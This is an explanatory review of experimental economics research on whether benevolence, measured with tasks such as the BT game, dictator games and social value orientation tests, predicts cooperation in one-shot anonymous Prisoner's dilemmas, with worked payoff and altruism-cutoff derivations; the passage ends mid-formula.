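# Does benevolence predict cooperation in one-shot anonymous Prisoner's dilemmas?

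## What is the question, and which games is it asked with?

In the Prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who formulated it at the RAND Corporation in 1950; Albert Tucker later formalized it. It has since become the standard simple model of a conflict between private and common interest. A player who cares only about money should refuse every time, but in experiments many people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again.

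A natural guess is that people who would raise a stranger's income when they can get nothing in return are also likely to cooperate in a one-shot anonymous Prisoner's dilemma. Economists can test this by giving the same person a chance to benefit a passive stranger and a Prisoner's dilemma to play, then comparing the choices. People might also cooperate without wishing the other player any particular good, because they expect cooperation in return or follow a rule about fair dealing. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, argues from a formal model that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other.

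### The game

*Benevolent Characteristics Promote Cooperative Behaviour Among Humans* (Capraro, Smyth and colleagues, 2014) uses a plain Prisoner's dilemma, played by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of two players receives 10 cents and either keeps the money or gives all of it to the other. The experimenters add 5 cents to any gift, so the other player receives 15. The table shows what each player earns in cents, with Player 1 first.

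| | Player 2 gives | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gives | 15, 15 | 0, 25 |
| Player 1 keeps | 25, 0 | 10, 10 |

Giving counts as cooperation here, and keeping counts as defection. Game theorists label the payoffs R for mutual cooperation (15), P for mutual defection (10), T for defecting on a cooperator (25) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). The game is a Prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also requires 2R > T + S, which ensures that mutual cooperation produces the largest total. The 10-cent game meets this condition, since 2R is 30 and T + S is 25.

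If the other player keeps, Player 1 gets 10 cents by keeping and nothing by giving. If the other player gives, she gets 25 cents by keeping and 15 by giving. She earns 10 cents more by keeping whatever the other player does, so defection (keeping) is a dominant strategy. The other player can reason the same way, and if both keep, each gets 10 cents instead of the 15 they would get if both gave.

Giving in this version always costs the giver 10 cents and always brings the other player 15 cents. But in one of the Prisoner's dilemmas that Charness and colleagues used, cooperating costs a player $4 if the other cooperates and $1 if the other defects, so how much a player expects cooperating to cost depends on what they think the other will do.

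The main text of the 2014 paper describes a benefit of 25 cents for a cost of 10. In the printed instructions, however, a gift is worth 15 cents, and a player who keeps their own 10 cents and receives a gift ends up with 25. In the instructions for the last experiment, the 10 cents given are doubled to 20, so R = 20, P = 10, S = 0 and T = 30, but the main text still describes the benefit as 25 cents.

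### What "one-shot" and "anonymous" take away

In a one-shot, anonymous game, the two players make one decision each and never learn who the other is. Experimenters impose both conditions to remove selfish reasons for cooperating. When the same two people play many rounds, each can later reward the other for cooperating or punish a refusal, and a good reputation is useful. Even a selfish player may then cooperate for most of the game, so cooperation in a repeated game is weak evidence of generosity.

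In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) noted that the leading reputation theory predicts no cooperation in one-shot games, because there is no later round in which a reputation could help a player. They found that some subjects cooperated anyway. A model in which some players get extra satisfaction from the act of cooperating could explain this, and they estimated that 12 to 13% of their subjects were altruists of this kind. The model did not fit play in their repeated games, so it does not fully explain why people cooperate.

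A player may have many reasons to cooperate even when she can't gain repayment or a better reputation. She may care about the stranger's income, dislike unequal outcomes, or expect the stranger to cooperate and not want to be the one who cheats. She may also cooperate out of habit. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review the argument that human psychology took shape in small groups where people met repeatedly, and that people cooperate in the laboratory because they mistakenly respond as they would in such groups. They also give the main objection, that people adjust to their circumstances, cooperating more in public than in private and less when a relationship is about to end.

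Players who are anonymous to each other are not necessarily anonymous to the researchers. Participants in the 2014 study typed in their worker ID before playing, so some may have wanted to look decent to whoever read the data. Players can also cooperate because they misunderstand the game, which may be mistaken for kindness. In the experiments that paired the two tasks, Capraro and colleagues therefore asked participants four questions about the game before they chose, and excluded anyone who got one wrong.

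### How often people cooperate

Cooperation rates vary a great deal. Charness and colleagues had 348 people in Santa Barbara play once each, with T at $7, P at $2 and S at $1, and changed only the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23% when that payoff was $3 to 34% at $4, 51% at $5 and 60% at $6. In a preliminary experiment by Gächter and colleagues, 62 people played 15 different one-shot games without learning any results in between, and cooperation ranged from 37% to 77% across the games. In eight further games run by the same researchers, 28% to 49% of Nottingham students cooperated, compared with 40% to 60% of Mechanical Turk workers. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) found in *The Online Laboratory* that 55% of 113 such workers cooperated in another version.

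The rate at which strangers cooperate thus depends on the payoffs and the pool of participants, so any comparison of benevolent people with others has to use the same payoffs and draw both groups from the same pool.

A still higher figure comes from a game that only resembles a Prisoner's dilemma. In *Homo cooperans* (2026), Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva and colleagues report that about two-thirds of 101,123 people in 125 countries cooperated with a stranger. Each player chose between $100 and $70, and if both took the smaller sum, $400 went to fighting global warming. Two cooperators earn less than two defectors, so the game doesn't satisfy R > P when only the players' own money is counted. Someone may cooperate in this game out of concern for the climate, without any particular concern for the other player.

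### Cooperation, altruism and benevolence

Capraro and colleagues define cooperation, altruism and benevolence. People cooperate when they pay an individual cost to give a greater benefit to the group, which in a Prisoner's dilemma is the pair. Suppose Player 1 has x₁ and Player 2 has x₂. Player 1 is altruistic towards Player 2 if she prefers the allocation (x₁ − c, x₂ + b) to (x₁, x₂), where c ≥ 0 is her cost and b > 0 is his benefit. She must also be acting unilaterally, with no way for him to reward her. Benevolence adds the condition that he ends up with more than she does, or x₂ + b > x₁ − c.

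Suppose Player 1 has 10 cents and a stranger has nothing. If she lets the stranger earn 5 cents at no cost to herself, that is altruism. Letting him earn a dollar, which leaves him with more than she has, is both altruism and benevolence.

The cost c may be zero, so a person can be benevolent in the 2014 sense without being willing to give up any money. For example, someone who lets a stranger have a dollar that she could never have kept qualifies. Someone who splits her own $10 evenly with a stranger gives up $5 but does not qualify, because the stranger ends up with no more than she does. Ordinary usage is broader and counts any unilateral generosity as benevolence, whoever ends up richer. Cooperation in the 10-cent game always costs 10 cents. Costless and costly giving may therefore be related to cooperation to different degrees, so each needs to be tested separately, with its own choice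 of task.

The definitions also show how close cooperation is to altruism. If Player 2 keeps, a gift from Player 1 moves the pair from (10, 10) to (0, 25), and this change in payoffs fits benevolence. If Player 2 gives, the same gift moves them from (25, 0) to (15, 15), which fits altruism but leaves neither player ahead. Cooperation differs from altruism because in a Prisoner's dilemma the other person also has a choice. Player 1 cannot influence that choice, but she can hope that Player 2 gives too.

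### Three numbers for reading the results

Researchers use a few standard statistics to report the link between the two behaviours. To illustrate them, suppose 200 people do both tasks. Of the 100 who were generous to a passive stranger, 60 cooperate in the Prisoner's dilemma, compared with 40 of the 100 who were not generous.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two things move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). In the example it is 0.2. With yes-or-no choices, even a small coefficient can accompany a noticeable difference in behavior. Charness and colleagues found a correlation of 0.286 between the payoff for mutual cooperation and the decision to cooperate, with cooperation rising from 23% to 60% as the payoff increased. Correlations between group averages are often higher, because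 averaging smooths out differences between individuals. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the climate-donation project, reports a correlation of 0.62 between a country's cooperation rate and the logarithm of its income per head. The correlation among individuals cannot be inferred from that figure.

An odds ratio compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. The odds of cooperating are the number of people who cooperate divided by the number who do not. When 60% of generous people and 40% of the rest cooperate, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, for the generous and 40/60, or about 0.67, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Generous people are 1.5 times as likely to cooperate (60% against 40%), not 2.25 times. Many experimenters use logistic regression, a method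 for predicting yes-or-no outcomes whose coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no relation. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. For the 200 people, p is about 0.005 on the usual chi-squared test. With only 20 people and the same proportions, 6 cooperators out of 10 against 4 out of 10, the correlation and the odds ratio stay the same but p rises to about 0.37.

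Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that 49% of American participants and 41% of Japanese participants cooperated with another human in a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma. The odds ratio was 0.72 and the p-value was 0.256. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in samples of about a hundred, but that doesn't show that the two countries are alike.

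### Association, forecast, cause

The question of whether benevolence predicts cooperation can include up to three separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

A correlation or an odds ratio measures whether benevolence and cooperation go together, and a p-value gives the probability of seeing an association at least as strong if the two were unrelated. Capraro and colleagues report a positive correlation in their paired experiments.

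Does knowing how someone behaved in the giving task help predict what they will do in the Prisoner's dilemma? In the invented sample, you would be right 60% of the time if you predicted that every generous person would cooperate and everyone else would defect, compared with 50% if you tossed a coin. The improvement is real but modest, and it would have to hold up among people outside the original sample before anyone relied on it. With a large sample, researchers can be confident that a difference exists even when it is too small to be useful for prediction. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 31 studies of one-shot Prisoner's dilemmas with 7,322 participants. Average cooperation was 49.7% for women and 45.2% for men (p < 0.0001). There is very little doubt about that difference, but it is nearly useless for guessing what a particular man or woman will do,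 since both averages are just under one half.

A strong association between benevolence and cooperation would not show that one causes the other. Both might come from something else, such as a rule about decent conduct that a person applies everywhere. Similarly, Charness and colleagues found that cooperators expected more cooperation from others, but they treated this only as a correlation and suspected that beliefs and actions affect each other.

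The usual remedy is random assignment, which Horton and colleagues describe as putting people into groups in a way that does not depend on how they will react to the treatment. In the climate-donation project, for example, researchers told a randomly chosen group that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026). People in that group expected more cooperation from others and cooperated more themselves. A benevolent character is harder to assign at random than information. The nearest an experimenter can come is to put people in a benevolent frame of mind for a few minutes, as Capraro and colleagues tried to do by having them write about kind or unkind acts before they played.

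## How do experiments measure benevolence?

Experimenters measure benevolence with tasks that differ most in what generosity costs the chooser. In some tasks she gives up nothing, and in others she pays for every cent a stranger gains. The possible motives for a generous choice also differ between tasks.

### The BT game

Capraro and colleagues designed the BT game for their 2014 study. Player 1 receives a sum L, which she keeps whatever she does. She then chooses a number b between 0 and H, where H is at least as large as L, and b is the most that Player 2 can earn. Player 2 starts with nothing and names a number t without knowing b. He earns t if it is no higher than b, and nothing otherwise.

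Suppose L is 10 cents and H is $1. If Player 1 sets the limit at 60 cents and Player 2 guesses 50, he earns 50 cents, but if he guesses 70, he earns nothing. Player 1 gets 10 cents either way. Capraro and colleagues call a limit of 0 malevolent and any limit above L benevolent. They call a limit equal to L inequity averse, because it lets Player 2 earn as much as Player 1 but no more.

In Study 1, 123 people played this version as Player 1. Nine set the limit at 0, three set it at 10 cents, and everyone else chose at least 40 cents. About 60% chose the full dollar, and the average limit was 82 cents. Capraro and colleagues concluded that benevolence exists, contrary to models in which people dislike unequal payoffs.

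Players picked a multiple of ten cents from 0 to 100, and nine of the eleven options count as benevolent, so someone clicking at random would look benevolent 82% of the time. But random clicking would put only 9% of people at the full dollar, so chance can't explain the 60% who chose it. Just before choosing, participants also answered a question about which choice would favour the other person most. This checked that they understood the game, but it also drew their attention to the kind option.

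Capraro and colleagues had Player 2 guess the limit because they also wanted to know whether people trust in the benevolence of others. The 124 people in that role guessed 63 cents on average, well below the average limit of 82 (p < 0.0001), and the researchers took this to mean that people underestimate each other's benevolence. That may be right, but someone who expects a limit of about 80 cents and isn't sure of it has good reason to guess lower, since a guess even slightly above the limit earns nothing. Given the limits people actually chose, though, a guess of $1 would have earned about 60 cents on average, and a cautious guess of 40 cents only about 36.

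Player 2's guess also makes Player 1's choice harder to interpret. If Player 2 guesses 60 cents, a limit of 50 cents leaves him with nothing, so it isn't necessarily half as generous as a limit of $1.

Capraro and colleagues ran a second version in which H was 10 cents, the same as L, with 133 people as Player 1. As a share of the maximum, the limits did not differ significantly from those in the $1 version (p = 0.538). But Player 2 can never earn more than Player 1 in this version, so no choice is benevolent in the narrow sense, and the most generous option only lets the two earn the same amount. The 10-cent version can still be used to identify people who would rather a stranger earned nothing, but not to distinguish benevolence from a preference for equal shares.

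### The Benevolence game

Capraro and Marcelletti (2014), in *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, used a simpler task without the guess. One person decides whether a sum of money, which she cannot keep, goes to a stranger or to nobody. In their experiment, a person who gave earned nothing from the game and the stranger earned 20 cents, which fits the narrow definition of benevolence. They report that about 80% of people usually give in this game, while often fewer than half choose the generous option in dictator games and Prisoner's dilemmas.

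The motives of the other 20% are less clear. The paper describes their choice as burning the money, but Capraro and Marcelletti described it as doing nothing when they explained the game to the people who had received a gift. Burning a stranger's money sounds hostile, while someone who does nothing may simply not care or not be paying attention.

A generous choice in either game is ambiguous too. The chooser may wish the stranger well, or she may want the experimenters to pay out as much as possible, whoever receives it. She may also be indifferent and pick the polite option because it costs her nothing.

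### What a free gift can reveal

Whether a person gives to a stranger depends on the cost as well as on her altruism. Suppose her utility is her own payoff plus a times the stranger's payoff, where a is her altruism weight. At a = 0.5, a dollar for the stranger is worth as much to her as 50 cents for herself. If it costs her p dollars to raise the stranger's income by one dollar, she gains a and loses p, so she gives when a > p.

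In a costless task, p is zero, and everyone with a positive weight gives as much as possible, whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.9. People with a negative weight, who prefer the stranger to have less, give nothing. People with a weight of zero have no reason to choose either way. An experimenter can therefore use a costless task to separate generous people from spiteful ones and, with less certainty, from indifferent ones, but learns almost nothing about how generous anyone is. At a price of 50 cents per dollar, only people with a weight above 0.5 give. An experimenter who offers the same person several prices can find the approximate price at which that person stops giving, and so estimate their weight.

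This simple formula predicts that people in the BT game will choose either 0 or the maximum unless they are indifferent, but roughly 30% of the players in Study 1 chose between 40 and 90 cents. These players may have been willing to let a stranger get ahead of them, but not too far.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, objected that benevolence as the 2014 study defined it costs the supposedly benevolent player nothing. Their formal definition of altruism requires a cost c greater than zero, and they consider a person more altruistic the more she is willing to give up.

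Capraro and colleagues can answer that their definition of benevolence allows a cost of zero. They removed the cost because people rarely give away more than half in dictator games, and they suspected that the expense was the reason. A free task tests whether people mind a stranger ending up richer than they are, and Study 1 suggests that most people don't.

The BT game doesn't measure sacrifice, however benevolence is defined. Someone who wouldn't give up a cent for a stranger can still set the limit at $1 and get the highest possible score. This objection applies even more to the paper's abstract, which describes benevolence as paying a cost, although nobody in the BT game pays one.

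### The dictator game

In a dictator game, the chooser receives a sum of money, decides how much to give to a stranger who received none, and keeps the rest.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues gave Spanish students €10 each and let them transfer any amount in steps of 10 cents. Every student chose as giver before the researchers assigned the roles at random. About 80% gave something, but nobody gave the whole €10. The median gift was €1.40 and the average was €2, or 20%, compared with an average of about 28% in Christoph Engel's review of many dictator games. The researchers then split the students at the median into high-altruism and low-altruism groups, so the high group included students who gave €2, who are altruistic but not benevolent in the narrow sense.

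The amounts people give are hard to explain with a single altruism weight. If the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given, the formula predicts that people with a weight below 1 will give nothing and people with a weight above 1 will give everything. Most givers keep some of the money. Many seem to care how the two shares compare, and an even split could come from a fairness rule as easily as from concern for the recipient.

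Capraro and Marcelletti used a binary version, in which people could only keep 20 cents or split it evenly. Of the 112 people who received their money from the experimenters, 43% split it. In two other groups, the money came from another participant's generosity, and 42% and 48% split it, which was not a significant difference. The binary choice is quick and easy to explain, but it records a person who would have given 4 cents as either selfish or fair, and it can't show whether anyone would have given more than half.

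Keeping the money doesn't always show selfishness, either. Some of the online participants wrote that they kept it because they didn't think the other person was real. Capraro and Marcelletti repeated their analysis without people who said this, gave no reason for their choice, or gave a reason that contradicted it. The share who split the money rose slightly, to between 45% and 50%, and the conclusions stayed the same.

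Some people also give because someone is watching. In *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), participants gave away 23% of their money when each dollar given cost them a dollar. *Giving According to GARP* also cites two earlier double-blind experiments, in which even the researchers couldn't know who gave what. Average gifts in those experiments were only 9.2% and 15%. The wish to look generous could distort results even more in tasks where generosity costs participants nothing.

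### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller tested whether people's generosity follows a consistent pattern when the price of giving changes. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger under eight or eleven sets of terms. Tokens were worth points, and a token could be worth more points to the student who kept it or to the stranger who received it. Each point was worth 10 cents. The researchers then carried out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random.

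Two of these decisions show how the method separates motives. The student has 40 tokens in each. In the first, a token is worth 3 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to the other person if she passes it on. In the second, a token is worth 1 point to her or 3 points to the other person. The table shows how many tokens three kinds of people would pass.

| What the person wants | Passes when giving is expensive | Passes when giving is cheap |
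|---|---|---|
| As much as possible for herself | 0 | 0 |
| Equal payoffs | 30 | 10 |
| The largest total for the pair | 0 | 40 |

The person who wants equal payoffs passes more tokens when giving is expensive, because she then has to pass 30 tokens for both people to end up with 30 points. An experimenter who saw only that decision might think she was the most generous of the three. When giving is cheap, the person who wants the largest total passes every token, which leaves the stranger with $12 and herself with nothing. The students passed an average of 8.0 tokens when giving was expensive and 12.8 when it was cheap.

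Of the 176 students, 40 were selfish in every decision, 25 always equalised payoffs and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would earn more from them. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three patterns, 47% were closest to selfish, 30% to equal payoffs and 22% to the largest total. Only 18 students made any choices that contradicted each other, and in most of those cases a tiny change would have removed the contradiction. So people's generosity is fairly consistent, but some generous people prefer equal payoffs while others prefer the largest total.

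In the last session, 34 students also faced choices designed to reveal jealousy. In one, the student had 10 points and the stranger had 130, and the student decided how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the student earned $1 and the stranger earned $13. A lower value would hurt the stranger but also cost the student money. Eight students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the stranger was ahead, but only one ever chose zero. Some people who dislike being behind will thus pay to narrow the gap, and a costless task lets them do so for free.

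### The social value orientation slider

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about another's payoff relative to her own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) presents a test of it with six main items. In each one, the test-taker picks a point on a line between two pairs of payoffs.

On one line, the options range from 85 for the chooser and 15 for the other person to 50 for the chooser and 100 for the other person. Choosing the generous end over the selfish end means giving up 35 so that the other person gains 85, or about 0.41 for each unit the other person gains. On another line, the chooser gives up one unit for each unit the other person gains, as in a dictator game. On a third, the chooser can give the other person anything from 15 to 85 and still receive 85 herself.

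Murphy and colleagues average the six payoffs the chooser took for herself and the six she gave to the other person, and turn the averages into an angle:

angle = arctan [(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

People with angles between 22.45° and 57.15° count as prosocial. Higher angles count as altruistic, angles from −12.04° up to 22.45° as individualistic, and lower ones as competitive. A person who always takes as much as she can for herself averages 92.5. If she gives the other person the full 85 on the item where her own payoff is fixed, the other person averages 55.8 and her angle is 7.82°. If she gives only 15, her angle is −7.82°, so she counts as individualistic either way.

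The participants' most common score was 7.82°. People with this score never gave up any of their own payoff to help the other person, but they gave the other person as much as possible when doing so didn't reduce their own. They would rank among the most benevolent players in a BT game, but the slider classifies them as individualists.

The slider gives stable results, at least over a short period. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, the correlation between their two angles was 0.915, and 89% stayed in the same category. It classified 58% of people as prosocial in one session and 64% in the other. But this label covers both people who want equal payoffs and people who want the largest total, since both can score around 37°. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to distinguish the two groups. Of 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45%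 to wanting the largest total.

### The equality-equivalence test

A person may be glad to help someone poorer and unwilling to help someone richer. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, designed a test that measures the two attitudes separately. The chooser makes ten decisions, and in every one she can choose €10 for herself and €10 for a stranger. In five of the decisions, the alternative puts the stranger ahead:

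| Alternative (chooser, stranger) | What choosing it over (€10, €10) means |
|---|---|
| €8, €13 | Giving up €2 so that the stranger gains €3 |
| €9, €13 | Giving up €1 so that the stranger gains €3 |
| €10, €13 | Letting the stranger gain €3 for free |
| €11, €13 | Gaining €1 while the stranger gains €3 |
| €12, €13 | Gaining €2 while the stranger gains €3 |

The row where a person starts choosing the alternative shows how she feels about a stranger who is better off. Someone who chooses it from the second row down will pay €1 but not €2 to give the stranger €3, which puts her altruism weight between about 0.33 and 0.67. Someone who rejects it even in the fourth row gives up €1 to stop the stranger getting ahead. The other five decisions work the same way, except that the stranger gets €7 in the alternative and is therefore behind.

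The middle row is a small benevolence game. People who won't pay a euro to help or harm the stranger look purely selfish, so Kerschbamer included this free choice to show which they prefer. Of the 92 Innsbruck students who answered consistently, 45 refused to pay either way. Most of them still chose the better outcome for the stranger when it was free, much like the people who scored 7.82° on the slider.

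The choices of about two-thirds of the 92 students leaned towards helping the stranger, both when he had more than they did and when he had less. Another 24% leaned towards reducing inequality in both cases, and fewer than 7% towards harming the stranger in both. Neither fellow students nor experimenters could link anyone's choices to their identity, so a wish to look good is less likely to explain the choices here than in most of the other tasks. The test assumes that a person's attitude depends only on whether the stranger has more or less than she does, not on how much more or less. Krawczyk and Le Lec tested this assumption in *How to elicit distributional preferences* and found that it generally holds.

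### Questionnaires

Researchers can also ask people how generous they are. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues cite Jeffrey Carpenter and others, who found that answers to survey questions about altruism correlated positively with giving in a dictator game. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also cite evidence linking dictator giving to behaviour outside the laboratory, including donating to charity and returning money from a misdirected letter. A questionnaire would need its own evidence of such a link.

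People who only say they would help a stranger give up nothing, and no stranger benefits. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) describes experimental economists' usual objection that, without real money, people may answer carelessly, say what sounds good or try to please the researcher. Paying people reduces the problem but may not remove it, especially online, where the stakes are often a dollar or less.

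The table below compares the tasks. For the games, the costs and gains are those in the experiments described above.

| Task | What the chooser gives up | What the other person gains | Motives that a generous choice can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT game | Nothing | Up to 10 cents or $1, depending on his guess | Kindness, wanting a larger total, politeness; also a liking for equality when H = L |
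| Benevolence game | Nothing | 20 cents | Kindness, wanting a larger total, politeness |
| Dictator game | One unit per unit given | Whatever the chooser gives | Kindness, fairness, wanting to look good |
| Dictator game with varying prices | From a quarter of a unit to four units per unit gained | Depends on the price and the gift | Kindness and wanting to look good; the pattern across prices separates equality from a larger total |
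| Social value orientation slider | Nothing on one item, varying amounts on others | Up to 85 units per item | Equality and a larger total, unless the chooser also answers the optional items |
| Equality-equivalence test | €0 to €2 per decision | €3 | Kindness and following a rule about helping |
| Questionnaire | Nothing | Nothing | Kindness, wanting to look good, a flattering view of oneself |

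## When should a benevolent person cooperate?

If giving a gift costs a person nothing, her choice shows only whether her altruism weight is above zero. Cooperating in a Prisoner's dilemma lowers her own payoff, so her altruism weight also has to be large enough to justify the loss. In many versions of the game, the size of the loss depends on what the other player does, which she has to guess.

### The altruism cutoff

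Suppose again that a player's utility is her own payoff plus a times the other player's payoff, and let q be the probability she gives to the other player's cooperating. If he cooperates, she earns R by cooperating and T by defecting, so cooperation costs her T − R. It also raises his payoff from S to R. If he defects, cooperation costs her P − S and raises his payoff from P to T. Weighting the two possibilities by how likely she thinks they are gives:

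expected cost to her = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

expected gain to him = q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)

She should cooperate when a times his expected gain is at least her expected cost. Hashidate defines K as (T − R) − (P − S) and writes the condition as:

a ≥ [(P − S) + qK] / [(T − P) − qK]

The right-hand side is what she expects to give up for each unit he gains. K is how much more she gives up by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. The main obstacle to cooperation is the temptation to exploit a cooperator if K is positive, and the fear of being exploited if K is negative. In any Prisoner's dilemma, she gives something up by cooperating whether he cooperates or defects, so the right-hand side is always above zero and a player with no altruism never cooperates.

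In the 10-cent game, with payoffs of 25, 15, 10 and 0, cooperation always costs a player 10 cents and gives the other player 15, so K is zero and the cutoff is 10/15, or 2/3. A player should therefore cooperate if she values a stranger's cent at least two-thirds as much as her own, and defect otherwise, whatever she expects the other player to do.

The doubled gift in the last experiment by Capraro and colleagues lowers the cutoff to 1/2. The main text of their paper describes a gift worth 25 cents, which would have lowered the cutoff to 0.4. Someone with a weight of 0.45 should therefore cooperate in the game the main text describes and defect in both games that participants actually played.

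Now suppose the payoffs are 28, 20, 10 and 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 8 if the other player cooperates and by 10 if he defects, so K is −2. The cutoff is 10/18, or about 0.56, for a player who is certain the other will defect, and 8/20, or 0.40, for one who is certain he will cooperate. A player with a weight of 0.5 should therefore cooperate if she thinks the other player is likely enough to cooperate, and defect otherwise.

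The opposite happens when K is positive, as in the version that Charness and colleagues ran with $3 for mutual cooperation. The table compares the cutoffs in several games.

| T, R, P, S | K | Cutoff at q = 0 | Cutoff at q = 1/2 | Cutoff at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 15, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 30, 20, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 28, 20, 10, 0 | −2 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
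| 7, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| 7, 6, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last two rows show the games with the least and most cooperation among the four that Charness and colleagues ran. For someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the cutoff falls from 0.71 to 0.20 as the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) rises from $3 to $6, which fits the rise in cooperation they observed. Hashidate proves that, whatever the player believes, increasing R never raises the cutoff and increasing the payoff for mutual defection (P) never lowers it.

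The formula fits people's stated expectations less well. In the $3 version, a player with a weight of 0.5 should cooperate only if she thinks the other player has at most a one-in-three chance of cooperating. If she is more optimistic, she should defect, because cooperating would cost her too much money. But Charness and colleagues found that cooperators were more optimistic than defectors. They may have wanted to return the cooperation they expected, or generous people may expect others to be generous too. The formula includes no wish to reciprocate, and it treats a player's belief about the other player as unrelated to her weight.

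### Who should give, and who should cooperate

The benevolence tasks also have cutoffs. The cutoff is 1 for a dictator game where each cent given costs a cent, and 0 for a costless task. The 10-cent Prisoner's dilemma has a cutoff of 2/3, which is between the two.

If a single weight determines all three choices, everyone who gives in the dictator game should also cooperate, and everyone who cooperates should also give when giving is free. Suppose 100 people have the weights below.

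| Altruism weight | Number of people | Gives when it is free | Cooperates in the 10-cent game | Gives in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 10 | No | No | No |
| Between 0 and 2/3 | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 1 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of 100 people, 90 give when giving is free, and 50 of those 90 (56%) cooperate. None of the ten who refuse to give cooperate, so the odds ratio is infinite, but the correlation between giving and cooperating is only 0.33. If you predicted that every giver would cooperate and every refuser would defect, you would be right about 60 of the 100.

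Dictator game giving predicts cooperation better in this example. All 20 givers cooperate, compared with 30 of the 80 people who keep their money, and the correlation is 0.5. A prediction based on giving would be correct for 70 of the 100 people. It would still miss 30 cooperators, who are altruistic enough to pay 10 cents for a stranger to get 15 but not for a stranger to get 10.

So even if altruism fully explained every choice, a researcher could find many people who give when it costs them nothing but defect, and many who cooperate but keep everything as dictators. Dictator givers who defect would count against a single weight, as would cooperators who refuse to give when it costs them nothing. Because people make mistakes, real data will contain a few of each, so the test is whether they are rare.

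This ordering also depends on the payoffs. The Prisoner's dilemma cutoff is below 1 for every belief only if cooperating raises the pair's total earnings whatever the other player does, which requires 2R > T + S > 2P. The 10-cent game meets this condition (30 > 25 > 20). The $3 game doesn't, because 2R is $6 and T + S is $8. In that game, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate needs a weight of 2 to cooperate herself, so she could give away all her money in a dictator game and still have good reason to defect.

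A fixed weight also can't explain why some people give only part of their money. A person may care a great deal about the first euro that goes to someone who has nothing and much less about the next. Her small gift would then show only that her weight is above 1 for that first euro. In the Prisoner's dilemma, the other player starts with 10 cents of his own, so she might well defect. The prediction that givers cooperate is therefore safer for people who give a lot.

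### If people dislike inequality

Generosity can also come from a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the best-known model of this kind, proposed by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, a person's utility in a two-player game is:

own payoff − e × (amount by which the other is ahead) − g × (amount by which she is ahead)

Here e stands for envy and g for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike having less money than others at least as much as they dislike having more, so e is at least as large as g. They also assume that g is at least 0 and below 1, since someone with a g of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead. Some people have neither envy nor guilt and care only about their own money.

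In a dictator game, giving away a dollar costs the giver a dollar and narrows her lead by two, so she gains from giving if her guilt, g, is above 1/2. She stops at an even split, because any further gift would cost her money and put her behind. Everyone with less guilt gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this prediction is too extreme, citing an experiment by Robert Forsythe and others in which about 60% of dictators gave something but less than half. They suggest that guilt may grow faster than the lead, which would make people willing to reduce a large lead but keep a small one.

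In the BT game, an inequity-averse Player 1 who could set Player 2's earnings directly would choose exactly L, the amount she has herself. Since he instead gets either his guess or nothing, she may set her limit a little above L. Suppose L is 10 cents and he guesses 15. If her limit allows it, he ends up 5 cents ahead, and envy lowers her utility by 5e. If her limit is lower, he gets nothing and she ends up 10 cents ahead, so guilt lowers her utility by 10g. She may prefer to let him have the 15 cents. But since envy is at least as strong as guilt, she should never want him to get more than 20 cents.

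Even with this allowance, the model fits Study 1 badly, because about 90% of the players set a limit of at least 40 cents. People with no envy or guilt don't care about the limit and might choose a high one, but Fehr and Schmidt put only about 30% of people in the group with no envy.

In a Prisoner's dilemma, an inequity-averse player feels guilty if she exploits a cooperator and envious if a defector exploits her. Hashidate derives the condition for her to cooperate:

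qg − (1 − q)e ≥ [(P − S) + qK] / (T − S)

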